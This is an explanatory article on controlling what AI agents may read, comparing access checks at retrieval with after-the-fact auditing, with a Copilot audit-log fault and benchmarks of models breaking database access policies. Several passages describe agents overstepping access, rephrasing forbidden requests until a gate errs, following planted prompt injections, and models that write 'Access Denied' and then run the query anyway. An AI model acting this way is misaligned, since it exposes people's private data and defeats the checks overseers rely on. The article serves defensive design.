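# Controlling what AI agents may read: access policies enforced at retrieval, and the limits of auditing afterward

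## What happens when an AI agent reads data, and where can the reading be checked?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are programs that search documents, query a database, open a mailbox or send a message. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary to a file. That single request can require an email search, several retrievals and a write to disk. Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the context, the text that the model works from at each step.

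Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may read or change what. It is decades older than language models, and companies already apply it to their staff and software. Agents complicate it because a model, rather than a person or a programmer, chooses what to read next, and because data in the model's context can reappear in anything it writes afterward.

### One request, step by step

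Suppose a budget analyst asks her company's agent for a report on department costs. The agent has tools for three stores of data, and the analyst may see only part of each:

- The document index covers the whole company. She may read budgets and supplier contracts, but not the board's papers on a planned round of redundancies.
- The salary table has a row for every employee. She may read the rows for marketing and logistics, the two departments whose costs she tracks.
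- The finance team shares a mailbox. She may open the budget folder, but not the folder in which managers discuss individual employees.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a kit with which developers build agents, sets out the cycle that such a request goes through. Applied to the analyst, it runs like this:

1. The analyst types her request. The software around the model, often called the harness, puts the request into the context along with standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and any earlier conversation.
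2. The model produces either an answer or a tool call, for example a search of the document index for "department costs 2026".
3. The harness runs the tool, and the tool fetches matching passages.
4. The harness adds the passages to the context and runs the model again.
5. The cycle repeats. A budget memo mentions overtime in logistics, so the model queries the salary table. The figures show a jump that the memo does not explain, so the model searches the mailbox.
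6. The model writes the report and makes no further tool call, which ends the loop. Had the analyst asked the agent to circulate the report, one more tool call would have sent it.

A quick question may take one or two rounds, and a complex task can chain dozens of tool calls. The analyst sees the report but may not see any of the reads used to produce it.

A tool call is structured text, and no data is read until the harness runs the tool. The harness is ordinary software that can block the call. Anthropic's kit lets developers block or alter a call before it runs. If a call is blocked, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. For example, an agent denied the whole salary table may ask for two departments instead, or look for the same figures somewhere else.

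### The terms of access control

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore the unit of accountability. The analyst is a principal, and so is the agent if the company gave it its own account. The identity company Okta warns in *How to Secure RAG Workflows*, a guide to document search with language models, that an agent's technical access often differs from the asking user's entitlements. If the agent's account can read every salary row, a check on that account will pass for every row, no matter who asked. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad authority uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it.

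The remedy is to ask whose authority a read relies on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces a chain of principals from the human user through the organization that runs the agent, the agent itself and any helper agents, down to the tool. The specific action must fall within what the right principal delegated, which here is the limited part of her authority that the analyst passed on. A valid credential somewhere along the chain is not enough. Okta describes the resulting limit as an overlap, in which the agent may read only what both the user's permissions and its own allow.

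A policy is a machine-checkable rule about which principals may do what to which data under which conditions. For example, "Budget analysts may read the salary rows of departments assigned to them" becomes a policy once someone writes it in a form that software can evaluate. Two components apply the policy. The enforcement point intercepts each request and passes it to the decision point, which looks up the relevant policies and returns a yes or a no. The enforcement point then lets the request through or blocks it. Nathalie Baracaldo of IBM Research describes this division as established security practice that also suits agents. Baracaldo (2026) explains in *From Alignment to Access Control* that keeping policies in a separate store lets administrators change them without touching the application. When the analyst takes over a third department, someone edits a record without changing the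 agent or its salary tool.

Policies differ in the information they use to decide access. Role-based access control uses the user's assigned role. The company defines a role called "budget analyst", attaches permissions to it and gives it to the right people. This is easy to administer but coarse, because two budget analysts get the same permissions even if one tracks logistics and the other engineering. To separate them by role alone, the company would need a new role for each combination of departments. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this proliferation "role explosion" in its *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*.

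Attribute-based access control compares properties of the user, the data and the situation at the moment of the request. Under this approach, the rule for the salary table allows an analyst to read a row if the row's department is one of the analyst's assigned departments. A rule for documents could use a sensitivity label such as "confidential", and rules can also include conditions such as the time of day. NIST treats role-based control as the special case in which the role is the deciding attribute.

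*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for document retrieval, tested on synthetic records, most of them from a clinic. The gate requires a permitted role and, for records about a person, an assignment to that person. In 235 pairings of requester and document, both conditions held. In another 367, the requester had a permitted role but no assignment. A check on roles alone would have allowed access in all of these pairings, most of them wrongly. The proportions depend on how the researchers composed the dataset, but any organization where many people share a job title will have the same problem.

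The attributes have to be trustworthy, though. Where a system cannot reliably supply one, such as the purpose of a request, Surapani and colleagues expect the policy either to refuse too much or to rely on attributes that came from the model it governs. If an agent fills in "purpose: cost report", that does not prove it will use the data for a cost report.

Two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder guide where to apply these controls. The first, least privilege, is that every program and user should hold only the privileges the job requires. An agent preparing the cost report doesn't need write access to the salary table, and department totals might serve as well as individual rows. Least privilege is harder to apply to agents because an agent's plan can require more access than its task does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with two plans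 for producing a report. In the first, the agent processes the approved records on the company's own machines. In the second, it retrieves a larger set of data and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, but the task doesn't need that plan, so limiting the agent to the permissions the plan requires would still give it too many.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every protected object, by every route. Suppose the database restricts access to the salary table, but a manager once emailed a spreadsheet of the same salaries to the finance team. If nothing checks access to the mailbox, the agent can read the salaries there. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. If the analyst hands logistics over to a colleague at noon, the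 system must also discard the logistics permission it stored that morning.

### Why nobody can list the reads in advance

An ordinary payroll program runs queries that a developer wrote, so reviewers can read the code and an administrator can grant only the access those queries need. Phone apps are similar. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the developer of an Android app chooses from a fixed set of permissions, and analysts can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no such program to inspect, only a task in plain language, which can change. In their example, a user first tells an agent to comment on an entry in a software project's issue tracker, then asks it to summarize the entry. The second request calls for different permissions from the first.

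The analyst's request is a small example of this. The agent searched the mailbox only because the salary figures contained a jump that the memo didn't explain. According to Zhou and Zhang, agents differ from conventional distributed systems in their control flow. Conventional systems fix in code which component calls which, while an agent assembles the sequence at run time from text that mixes instructions with retrieved data. Some of that text may come from an attacker. If the model wrongly follows a planted sentence as an instruction, which is known as a prompt injection, that sentence can also determine what the agent reads next.

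Asking for permission up front is therefore a weak safeguard. If the agent asks the analyst to approve "mailbox access", she has to answer before anyone knows which messages it will read. Surapani and colleagues consider such advance approval even weaker than the broad consent screens of ordinary web services, because the sequence of calls does not yet exist.

The company cannot list the agent's reads in advance, but it can write a policy that determines whether each one is allowed. An engineer's row is off limits to this analyst no matter when the agent requests it. The gate that Thornton and colleagues built works this way. It checks the requester's role, setting and assignments and the document's label, but not the wording of the request, so neither the user nor the model can get access to more data by rephrasing the request.

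### Four places for a check

A system can check an agent's access to data before the search, after the search but before the results enter the agent's context, before the agent responds or acts, or afterward in the logs. Later checks can prevent less. The table follows an engineer's salary row, which the analyst is not allowed to see.

| Place of the check | What may already have happened | What the check can still prevent |
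|---|---|---|
| Before the search | The model has written a query that would return the row | The query reaching the row at all |
| Between search and context | The tool has found or fetched the row | The model receiving it |
| Before output or action | The model has read the row and may have used it in its plan | The salary appearing in the report or leaving in an email |
| In the logs, afterward | The salary has reached the analyst or an outsider | The same read happening again |

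Checks at the first two places count as retrieval-time enforcement because they happen before the result enters the context. Before the search, the enforcement point can refuse the call or narrow it to permitted items. Checking early also helps in document search. Thornton and colleagues note that if a system ranks documents by their sensitive content and checks permissions afterward, the order of the results can itself reveal something about that content. Their design first resolves the query to a list of candidate identifiers, then uses each candidate's label to decide whether to permit it, and fetches only the permitted documents.

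A filter can check each search result again before it enters the model's context. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of systems that answer from passages found by a search and added to the model's context, describes a second permission check at this point. The review also notes that, even with both checks, a document the user is allowed to read can contain an attacker's instructions, and that ordinary permission rules do little to constrain the model once it has the text.

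For chatbots without tools, a filter on the final answer could prevent many leaks. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) gives five reasons why such a filter is not enough for agents. An agent draws on many kinds of store. Sensitive data passes through queries, retrieved rows, tool arguments and working notes before there is an answer to filter. Memory can carry data from one session into another, even to a different user. The agent often has broader permissions than its task requires. Finally, each redaction makes the answer less useful. For example, if an agent pastes an engineer's salary into a query to an outside service, a filter on its final report will neither detect nor prevent the leak.

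A check before each action is still necessary, because permission to read data does not include permission to send it. The analyst's right to read logistics salaries does not allow her agent to email them to a supplier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places an enforcement point between the agent and every tool, where it can stop an agent with lawful access to data from sending a message, or refer the proposed action to a human for review. The check must also take earlier steps into account, because sending an email is harmless in itself, as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) observes. That paper proposes a monitor that records which messages and tool results influenced each action. Information-flow control develops this idea by tracking labels on data as the agent uses it.

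Designers have to choose which component performs the check as well as when it happens. Surapani and colleagues compare six options: a guard beside the model, the software that coordinates the agent's steps, a wrapper around each tool, a gateway in front of the tool servers, the operating system's sandbox, and the service that holds the data. A check near the model can take into account that the task is a cost report, but a call that takes another path bypasses it. A check at the database is much harder to avoid, but it can often identify only the account that presented the credential, which may be the agent's rather than the analyst's. Surapani and colleagues recommend layered checks, with the data service confirming the final operation.

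Auditors see the logs only after the agent has read the data, so an audit can't prevent that read. The company can block future reads by revoking the agent's access to the salary table, but, as Zhou and Zhang point out, revocation cannot recall information that a recipient already has. Records are also useful while the agent is still running. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash can act on a single user approval several times, and preventing this requires a persistent count of how many times each approval has been used. Records also have to identify both the agent and the user it acted for. If the log shows only that the agent's account read the salary table, nobody can tell which employee asked. Okta advises logging which agent acted, under whose delegation, on what data and when.

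## Why is it not enough to audit what an agent has read?

Auditing works when someone can repair the damage or when the prospect of punishment keeps violations rare, but an agent's reads often meet neither condition. Auditing does have advantages. A company could let the budget analyst's agent read whatever it requests, log every read and review the log the next morning. This would be easier to run than a gate, because nobody would have to write rules for unforeseeable needs and no task would stall because a rule was too strict. Several prominent computer scientists have argued that online security should rely more on this kind of review, as much of offline life does.

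### The case for reviewing afterward

In *Usable Security*, Lampson (2009) concludes that a system can be very permissive about access if its owner can punish or undo misbehavior afterward, using an audit as evidence. Burglars can get through most front doors, but according to Lampson they mostly stay away because even a small chance of jail makes burglary not worth the risk. Banks instead rely on reversing bad transactions.

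In *Information Accountability*, Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues (2008) apply the idea to personal data. Their model is the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets credit bureaus collect a great deal about people but restricts use of the results to credit and employment purposes. A lender that turns someone down has to point to the data behind the decision, and people can see and correct their records. Weitzner and colleagues also argue that harm often comes from how information is used rather than from its disclosure. In their example, a mother researches her child's chronic illness online, and an employer then rejects her, apparently because the family's health costs might be high. In their view, the employer's decision wronged her, and making her hide her reading would only restrict her further.

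Scale is another reason to prefer review. Udell (2002), in *ACLs don't scale, accountability does*, cites a speech in which the security executive Dan Geer argued that lists of who may access what stop working as systems grow, while surveillance and accountability keep working. A table pairing 10,000 employees with 10 million documents would have 100 billion cells. This objection is somewhat weaker now because attribute-based rules do not need a cell for each pair, although someone still has to keep the attributes accurate.

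Sometimes nobody can tell whether access is proper without first looking at the data. Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues (2011), in *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, give the example of copyright, where a researcher has to read an article to decide whether a planned use of it needs the author's permission. Similarly, when an agent's tool retrieves an unlabeled document, the document's sensitivity may be clear only from its text. A gate can handle this case because software outside the model can inspect the text before passing it on.

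Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, built a working system along these lines and called the approach optimistic access control. In his example, an employee with a deadline that day finds that someone has changed the printer settings, but the administrator is away and employees aren't allowed to edit the settings. Povey divides actions into legitimate, questionable and dangerous ones. Conventional systems allow only legitimate actions. Povey's system still forbids dangerous actions, but it allows questionable ones, such as repairing the printer settings, and logs them so that an administrator can reverse them later.

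### A read leaves nothing to reverse

Povey's prototype copies a file before the user changes it, so it can restore the old version if the administrator disapproves of the change. A read does not change the file, so there is nothing to restore. If the analyst has read an engineer's salary in the agent's report, deleting the report will not make the analyst forget the number.

Povey found a version of this problem even with changes to files. If a user briefly loosens the permissions on the system's password file, the program can tighten them again, but the administrator can never be sure what the user did in the meantime. Povey's design also builds on an earlier argument that commercial systems mainly need to keep data correct, whereas military systems mainly need to keep it secret. Restoring a file only helps with correctness.

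Some forbidden reads do no lasting harm. If the agent reads a password, the company can change it. A draft press release is secret only until publication. A salary in the agent's context may go no further if someone notices in time and deletes the session. But the company cannot replace a disclosed medical history, and staff who have learned of a redundancy plan will act on it. Irreversibility therefore matters most for data that stays sensitive for years and for plans that depend on temporary secrecy.

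The argument about harmful use does little to change this. Weitzner and colleagues were concerned mostly with data that was already public or that others could infer from public sources, and restricting access to one copy achieves little when other copies circulate. The company still controls who sees its salary table, but it would have far less control over what a rival's recruiter did with the figures.

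### What a monitor can enforce

The difference between stopping a read and recording it can be stated exactly. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asks which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps one at a time and halting the program before a step that would break the rule. The monitor has information only about what the program has done so far, not about what it will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances.

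Call a run $\sigma$, a sequence of steps, and write $\sigma[..i]$ for its first $i$ steps. Let $p(\sigma)$ be true if the run complies with the rule. Schneider shows that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. It judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs.
2. No later step can repair a violation. If a partial run $\tau$ breaks the rule, so does every continuation of it: $\neg p(\tau) \Rightarrow \neg p(\tau\sigma)$ for every $\sigma$.
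3. Every violation happens at some definite point. If $\neg p(\sigma)$, then $\neg p(\sigma[..i])$ for some finite $i$.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some specified bad thing never happens. "No read without permission" is a safety property because a monitor can check each run on its own, the violation occurs at the first unpermitted read, and nothing the agent does later makes that read permitted.

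The condition that no later step can repair a violation reflects the fact that nobody can undo a disclosure. A reviewer with a complete log can apply the same test $p$ and find the step $i$ at which the run broke the rule, but by then the agent has read the document, and every continuation of the run is in violation too. A monitor applies the test one step earlier, when the agent has requested the document but not received it. The monitor doesn't have to end the run. Schneider notes that it makes no material difference if a forbidden step is instead replaced with an acceptable one, as an agent's software does when it gives the model a refusal in place of the document.

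Monitors can also take earlier steps into account. According to Basin et al. (2012), access rules that depend on history belong to the same class. For example, a gate could let the analyst's agent read 500 salary rows a day and block the 501st.

A monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property, but that is not sufficient. The monitor must also have complete mediation, meaning that it checks every access, be protected from tampering by the agent, and be able to stop a step before it happens. Schneider gives the example of a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this limit because it can detect that the time has run out but cannot stop time from passing. Similarly, someone reviewing a log the next morning can see what the agent read but can no longer prevent it.

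Some rules suit audit better than monitoring, such as "every emergency read must eventually receive a written justification". Right after an emergency read, the run does not yet comply, but a later step can fix that. The rule therefore fails the condition about repair, so no monitor of this kind can enforce it exactly, and someone has to check afterward.

Neither a log nor a monitor can fully establish whether a salary influenced the final report. Schneider explains that information flow depends partly on what the output would have been in other possible runs, and logs and monitors cover only the run that took place. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as a ban on sending any message after reading a file, but it will then block harmless messages too. A monitor that refuses every step prevents all forbidden reads but makes the agent useless.

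### How far an agent gets before the review

In a hypothetical case, an agent starts work at 5 p.m. and reads 20 documents a minute. A reviewer opens the log at 9 a.m., 16 hours later. By then the agent may have made up to 20 × 60 × 16 = 19,200 reads. A person spending three minutes on each document without a break would have read 320 in the same time.

Faster review helps because the number of reads before detection is the reading rate multiplied by the delay. At 20 reads a minute, an automatic alert that cuts the delay to one minute still allows 20 reads. To stop the agent that quickly, the alert has to pause it without waiting for a person, which requires a rule precise enough to act on. If the delay falls to zero, the alert works as an access control because it blocks the read itself.

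*The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock, 2026), written for the network company Cloudflare, makes the same point about existing security tools. An agent with a database connection and internet access can read a table and send it to an outside address before a control designed for human activity has finished sampling. Silverlock concludes that preventive controls have to operate in the path of each action. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument about speed does not depend on its products.

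Gates also make mistakes. In another Copilot fault, the assistant summarized emails labeled confidential. If $N$ of an agent's requests are forbidden and a gate wrongly passes a fraction $e$ of them, $eN$ forbidden reads are left for audit to find. The table applies this to the 19,200 requests. It assumes that 5% are forbidden, that the gate wrongly passes 2% of those and wrongly refuses 1% of the permitted ones, and that reviewers recognize 80% of the forbidden reads.

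| | Audit alone | Gate followed by audit |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 960 | 960 |
| Forbidden reads that take place | 960 | about 19 |
| Forbidden reads that reviewers miss | 192 | about 4 |
| Permitted requests wrongly refused | 0 | about 182 |

The comparison overstates the benefit of combining the gate with the audit, because it treats their errors as independent. If someone has wrongly marked a board paper as public, the gate will let the agent read it, and the log will show an ordinary read of a public document.

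The meaning of $e$ also depends on how the gate decides. If it judged each new wording of a request independently, with a 2% chance of error, an agent that tried 20 wordings for the same document would get it about a third of the time, since $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$. A gate that decides from the user's attributes and the document's label makes the same decision however the request is worded. Its errors are confined to documents with wrong labels or rules, but it will repeat them until someone corrects the label or rule.

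### Whom an audit deters

Feigenbaum and colleagues discuss a definition under which someone is accountable to a policy if every violation carries a positive probability of punishment. A violator is punished if the violation leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. In simplified form, the threat deters a person when $qF > g$, where $q$ is the chance of getting caught, $F$ is the harm from the punishment and $g$ is the gain from the violation. An employee who looks up a colleague's salary out of curiosity gains little and could lose their job, so even a small $q$ may deter them.

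It is unclear what $F$ would be for an agent. An agent has no wages or career to lose, and its run may be over before anyone opens the log. The company can switch it off or have the model retrained, which may well change later behavior, but this is more like repairing a machine than carrying out a threat. A model might also read more cautiously if its instructions mention that reviewers check the log, but then the company is relying on the model's disposition to follow instructions rather than on a penalty.

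The people around the agent can still be deterred, including an analyst who deliberately uses it to snoop. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio argues that the business leader who approved an agent's use should own the outcome. Deterrence works less well for reads that nobody intended. The analyst who asked for a cost report did not know that the agent would search the mailbox, so the threat of punishment could not have led her to prevent that search. The people who set the agent's permissions could have prevented it, and they have a reason to install a gate if the company holds them accountable.

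Outside attackers who plant instructions in documents are even harder to deter. Lampson acknowledges that victims of attacks over the internet struggle to find the culprits. He proposes accepting risky input only from parties that someone can punish, which he notes is itself a form of access control.

### When the log is wrong

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's files, and it normally leaves an audit record of each file it opens on a user's behalf. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that these records were unreliable while testing a feature his company was developing. His article *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* (2025) reports that when a user asked for a summary of a file, the log recorded the access. When the user also asked Copilot not to link to the file, Copilot still gave the summary, but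 the log was empty.

An employee preparing to join a competitor could have used this deliberately. Korman stressed that gaps could also arise by chance, since he had found the fault without looking for it. He later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

Korman reported the fault to Microsoft immediately. By July 10 Copilot's behavior had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still listed its staff as trying to reproduce the fault. On August 2 Microsoft told him that a full fix would come on August 17 and that he could publish the next day. It rated the fault "important" rather than "critical". It declined to assign a CVE number, the industry's standard identifier for a vulnerability, because customers did not have to install anything. On August 14 it told him that it had no plans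 to notify customers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* records the same rating and the decision not to notify, based on Korman's account. Korman objected that organizations subject to US health privacy law might be relying on these logs to meet their legal duties. He warned that anyone who had used Copilot before August 18 might have an incomplete log without knowing it.

An independent test suggests that the fix works. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, describes asking Copilot to summarize a document without linking to it or citing it. The audit record now listed the files involved. The article's description of the original gap differs slightly from Korman's: it says the audit event lacked the file's name. Either way, an investigator searching the log for that file would have missed the read.

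Office 365 for IT Pros also notes that Copilot can open only what the signed-in user has permission to see. The logging fault therefore hid reads without giving anyone access to more files. A company that had replaced its access checks with auditing would have had no limit on what Copilot could open and no record of the hidden reads.

Many organizations doubt that their own logs are complete. Zorz reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, published in October 2026, in which 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. About a quarter said that, in the past year, an AI system had accessed data it should not have. The survey measures what respondents believe about their logs, which may differ from what a test would find. The expert commentary on it comes from Illumio, which sells tools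 for limiting how far an intruder can move between systems.

Even a complete list of the files an agent opened may not give an investigator enough information. An entry can show that the agent opened a 200-page file but not which passages entered its context, and establishing which of those passages shaped the answer is even harder. Silverlock recommends recording the data returned as well as the data requested. Components outside the model should produce these records, because an attacker who can influence the model's actions can also influence its account of them. Encrypted traffic and activity outside the monitored routes will still leave gaps in the records.

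More detailed logs also create problems. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a law firm's warning that opposing lawyers could demand any file that Copilot consulted, even briefly. Feigenbaum and colleagues point out that nobody wants a record of their every mouse click, but it is unclear how to prove compliance without one.

A complete log also requires a component on every route to the data. Weitzner and colleagues propose "accountability appliances" that mediate access to data sources and keep the records. A component in that position could refuse a read as well as record it. A company that has built one has already done much of the work needed to enforce access policies at retrieval. It still has to write the rules and deal with wrong refusals.

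### Emergency access in hospitals

Wrongly denying a clinician access to a patient's records can be fatal. Røstad (2009), in *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, argues that care is too unpredictable for strict access rules and that clinicians need a way around them in emergencies. Many records systems provide one, called "break-the-glass" after the pane that covers a fire alarm. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe a doctor seeing a patient from another practice. She enters her medical ID and a brief description of the emergency, and the system logs both and grants her temporary access. Reviewers check the log periodically, and the legal and professional consequences of a false claim discourage abuse.

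In practice, staff have used such exceptions routinely. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined logs from a hospital's records system and found that exceptions were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. The log was so large, and the stated reasons so uninformative, that auditing it for misuse was not feasible. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study of access methods in Norway in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, had authorized themselves to open about half of 100,000 patients' records.

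The deterrent was also weak. *Elektronisk pasientjournal og taushetsplikt* reports on inspections that Helsetilsynet, the Norwegian health supervisor, made at two large hospital trusts in 2006. Clinical staff who snooped in electronic records ran little risk of discovery because the control systems were deficient. The threat of punishment should have worked better on these staff than on software, because they could lose their jobs.

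Later research made hospital audits more practical. Because detailed access rules are hard to specify and maintain in a hospital, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, present a method that looks for a reason behind each logged access, such as an appointment between the patient and the employee who opened the record. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), such explanations accounted for over 94% of accesses. Reviewers can then skip most of the log, but in a hospital with a million accesses they could still have tens of thousands to examine. An explained access may also be improper, since a doctor with an appointment can read more than the appointment requires.

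It is uncertain how well this method would transfer to agents. An appointment is real evidence because it exists independently of the person who opens the record. The most obvious explanation for an agent's read is its task, but "the analyst asked for a cost report" would fit nearly every read in the run, including the mailbox search. Useful explanations would have to be narrower, for example that the row belongs to a department whose costs the report covers. The system could often check a rule that specific before allowing the read.

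### Dividing the work between gate and audit

The case for exceptions still applies in part to agents, because nobody can foresee everything a task will require and refusing access causes problems of its own. A paper on file sharing, discussed in Schneier's *Laissez-Faire Access Control*, argues that people who cannot share files through the approved system find other means, usually less confidential and harder to audit. An analyst whose agent cannot open the budgets may paste them into a personal chatbot account. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) compares too little access to a denial of service for people trying to do their jobs.

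Povey's categories suggest a compromise if the company sorts reads by the harm a disclosure would do. It can let the agent read old project plans and the staff handbook freely and audit those reads afterward. It can refuse access to medical files outright. It could offer a limited exception for reads between these extremes that may turn out to be necessary, such as a supplier contract from a department the analyst does not cover.

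*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes a way to keep such an exception small for patient records. One component assesses the evidence of an emergency, and an approved request yields a signed token that lists which records it covers and when it expires. A separate component enforces those limits and releases only the smallest set of records relevant to the emergency. An agent's exceptions could work the same way, with a person deciding whether to grant them. If the model could declare its own emergencies, the reason in the log would be text the model wrote, perhaps because it followed a planted instruction. The Norwegian figures also suggest that an exception that is easy to use soon becomes the normal way to get access.

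A 2026 opinion article by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, argues that decisions to allow, constrain or stop a step have to be made while the agent is running, whereas anomaly detection and rule tuning can often wait. The article also warns that users stop trusting an overly aggressive gate, and that a company has to decide in advance what happens when the gate itself fails. If the gate blocks every read during an outage, work stops, and if it allows every read, the company has only auditing to rely on.

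Even with a gate in place, reviewers still have to find the forbidden reads it let through and work out who received the data. They also have to check that exceptions were justified and that the rules still fit the work. Silverlock proposes comparing each type of task with its logs. If many successful runs never used a permission, the system suggests removing it. If a refusal keeps coinciding with failed work, the system suggests a wider permission. The person who owns the policy has to approve that change, and it applies only to later tasks. Repeated refusals alone are weak evidence, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

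Reviewers should test the log too. Korman found the Copilot fault because he knew which file he had asked about and could see that its record was missing. A company can run the same test regularly by having an agent read a known document, sometimes telling it not to mention the source, and then checking whether the log recorded the read.

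## Can the model itself be trusted to respect access rules?

Building a gate on every route to the data takes work. It would take less work to write the access rules into the model's instructions, or train the model to follow them, and let it decide what to query and what to reveal. The analyst's agent would get a line such as "this user may see salaries only for marketing and logistics", and nothing else would restrict the model's access to the salary table.

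*LLMAC* (2026) proposes having a language model decide access requests. Administrators would no longer have to choose between role-based and attribute-based control, because a model can work with both kinds of rules. It can also learn conditions that are awkward to program, such as the stage a piece of work has reached. The proposal's value depends on how reliably the model follows the rules, including when someone is trying to make it break them.

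### Models that write database queries

Databases are well suited to testing whether a model respects access rules, because software can determine exactly which columns a query touches. Text-to-SQL systems turn a question in plain language into SQL, the standard language for database queries. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) adds access rules to three public collections of such questions: Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench. The resulting benchmark covers 53 databases and 21,502 cases, each pairing a question with a user's role. A language model proposed the roles and their permissions, and human reviewers rejected or revised implausible ones.

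For each case, a model received the question, the role's permissions and the database's schema, which is a description of its tables and columns. It had to write a query or refuse. Each question comes with a reference query $Y^*$ written by an expert. Let $\mathrm{Perm}(Y^*)$ be the columns and operations that this query needs, and $\Pi_r$ those that role $r$ permits. The model should answer if

$$\mathrm{Perm}(Y^*) \subseteq \Pi_r$$

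and refuse otherwise.

A model violates the access rules if it writes any query for a question it should have refused, or if it answers a permitted question with a query that touches forbidden columns. The violation rate is the share of all cases in which either happens. The last row of the table shows how many cases called for a refusal.

| Violations, % of all cases | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
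|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1 | 8.8 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 21.2 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coding version | 33.6 | 49.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 50.2 | 66.4 | 72.9 |
| Snowflake Arctic R1, 7 billion parameters | 48.7 | 65.1 | 82.0 |
| *Cases that call for a refusal* | *47* | *65* | *76* |

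The small open models, which scored lowest, hardly applied the policy. Gemma's violation rates on Spider and BIRD roughly equal the share of questions it should have refused, and it never wrongly refused a permitted one, so it was answering nearly everything. GPT-5 did much better, but its violation rates understate how often it failed to refuse, because they are computed over all questions, including those the role is permitted to ask. If all its violations were on questions it should have refused, it mishandled about 6%, 16% and 23% of those questions.

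Many violations, however, leak nothing. In Fei and Yang's breakdown of five models' results on BIRD, GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations per pass through the 1,534 questions, and in about 126 of them its query used only permitted columns. Suppose the analyst may see job grades but not salaries, and asks which department pays best. A model that ranks departments by average job grade has failed to refuse, and its answer may well be wrong, but it has disclosed no salary. GPT-5-mini named a forbidden column in about 4.5% of cases. Even then, a database with its own access rules would have rejected the query.

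### Why hiding columns can backfire

An obvious way to stop models from using columns they should leave alone is to delete those columns from the schema they receive. Fei and Yang tried this on BIRD. The violation rate fell from 65% to 55% for the Snowflake model, from 50% to 40% for DeepSeek's coding version and from 33% to 29% for a larger Gemma model, but it rose from 12.7% to 26.8% for GPT-5-mini.

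The likely reason is that the model can compare a full schema with the policy. If the schema lists a salary column and the policy does not, the model can infer that a question about salaries needs forbidden data. Once the column is removed from the schema, the model cannot determine whether the data is forbidden or stored under another name. Fei and Yang found that models given the reduced schema tended to build a query from the permitted columns instead of refusing. GPT-5-mini did so about 266 times per pass, up from 126. The weaker models' refusal rates had little room to fall, since these models rarely refused even with the full schema.

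GPT-5-mini also named more forbidden columns when it could not see them, about 144 per pass compared with 69 when it could. The names were presumably easy to guess from the question, because it almost never named a column that did not exist. Hiding the columns did reduce the number of queries that would have returned the correct answer to a forbidden question, from 43 to 30 for GPT-5-mini and from 329 to 54 for DeepSeek's coding version. Hiding columns makes them harder to use correctly, but blocking access to them requires a check on the query.

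### Longer policies and a second model

Real policies are often long, and longer policies are harder to follow. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared three designs on older and smaller models. In the first, a single model decided whether to grant the request and wrote the query. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the policy. The third used a model fine-tuned for the task, which means it was trained further on examples of correct answers and refusals. The table shows how often each design granted a request that the policy forbade.

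| Requests wrongly granted | Short policies | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with examples in its prompt | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| Second model checks the query | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The short policies averaged about 2,700 characters and the long ones about 22,700. The second model was the best safeguard with the short policies, but it let through a third of forbidden requests with the long ones. Some smaller models also wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the query anyway.

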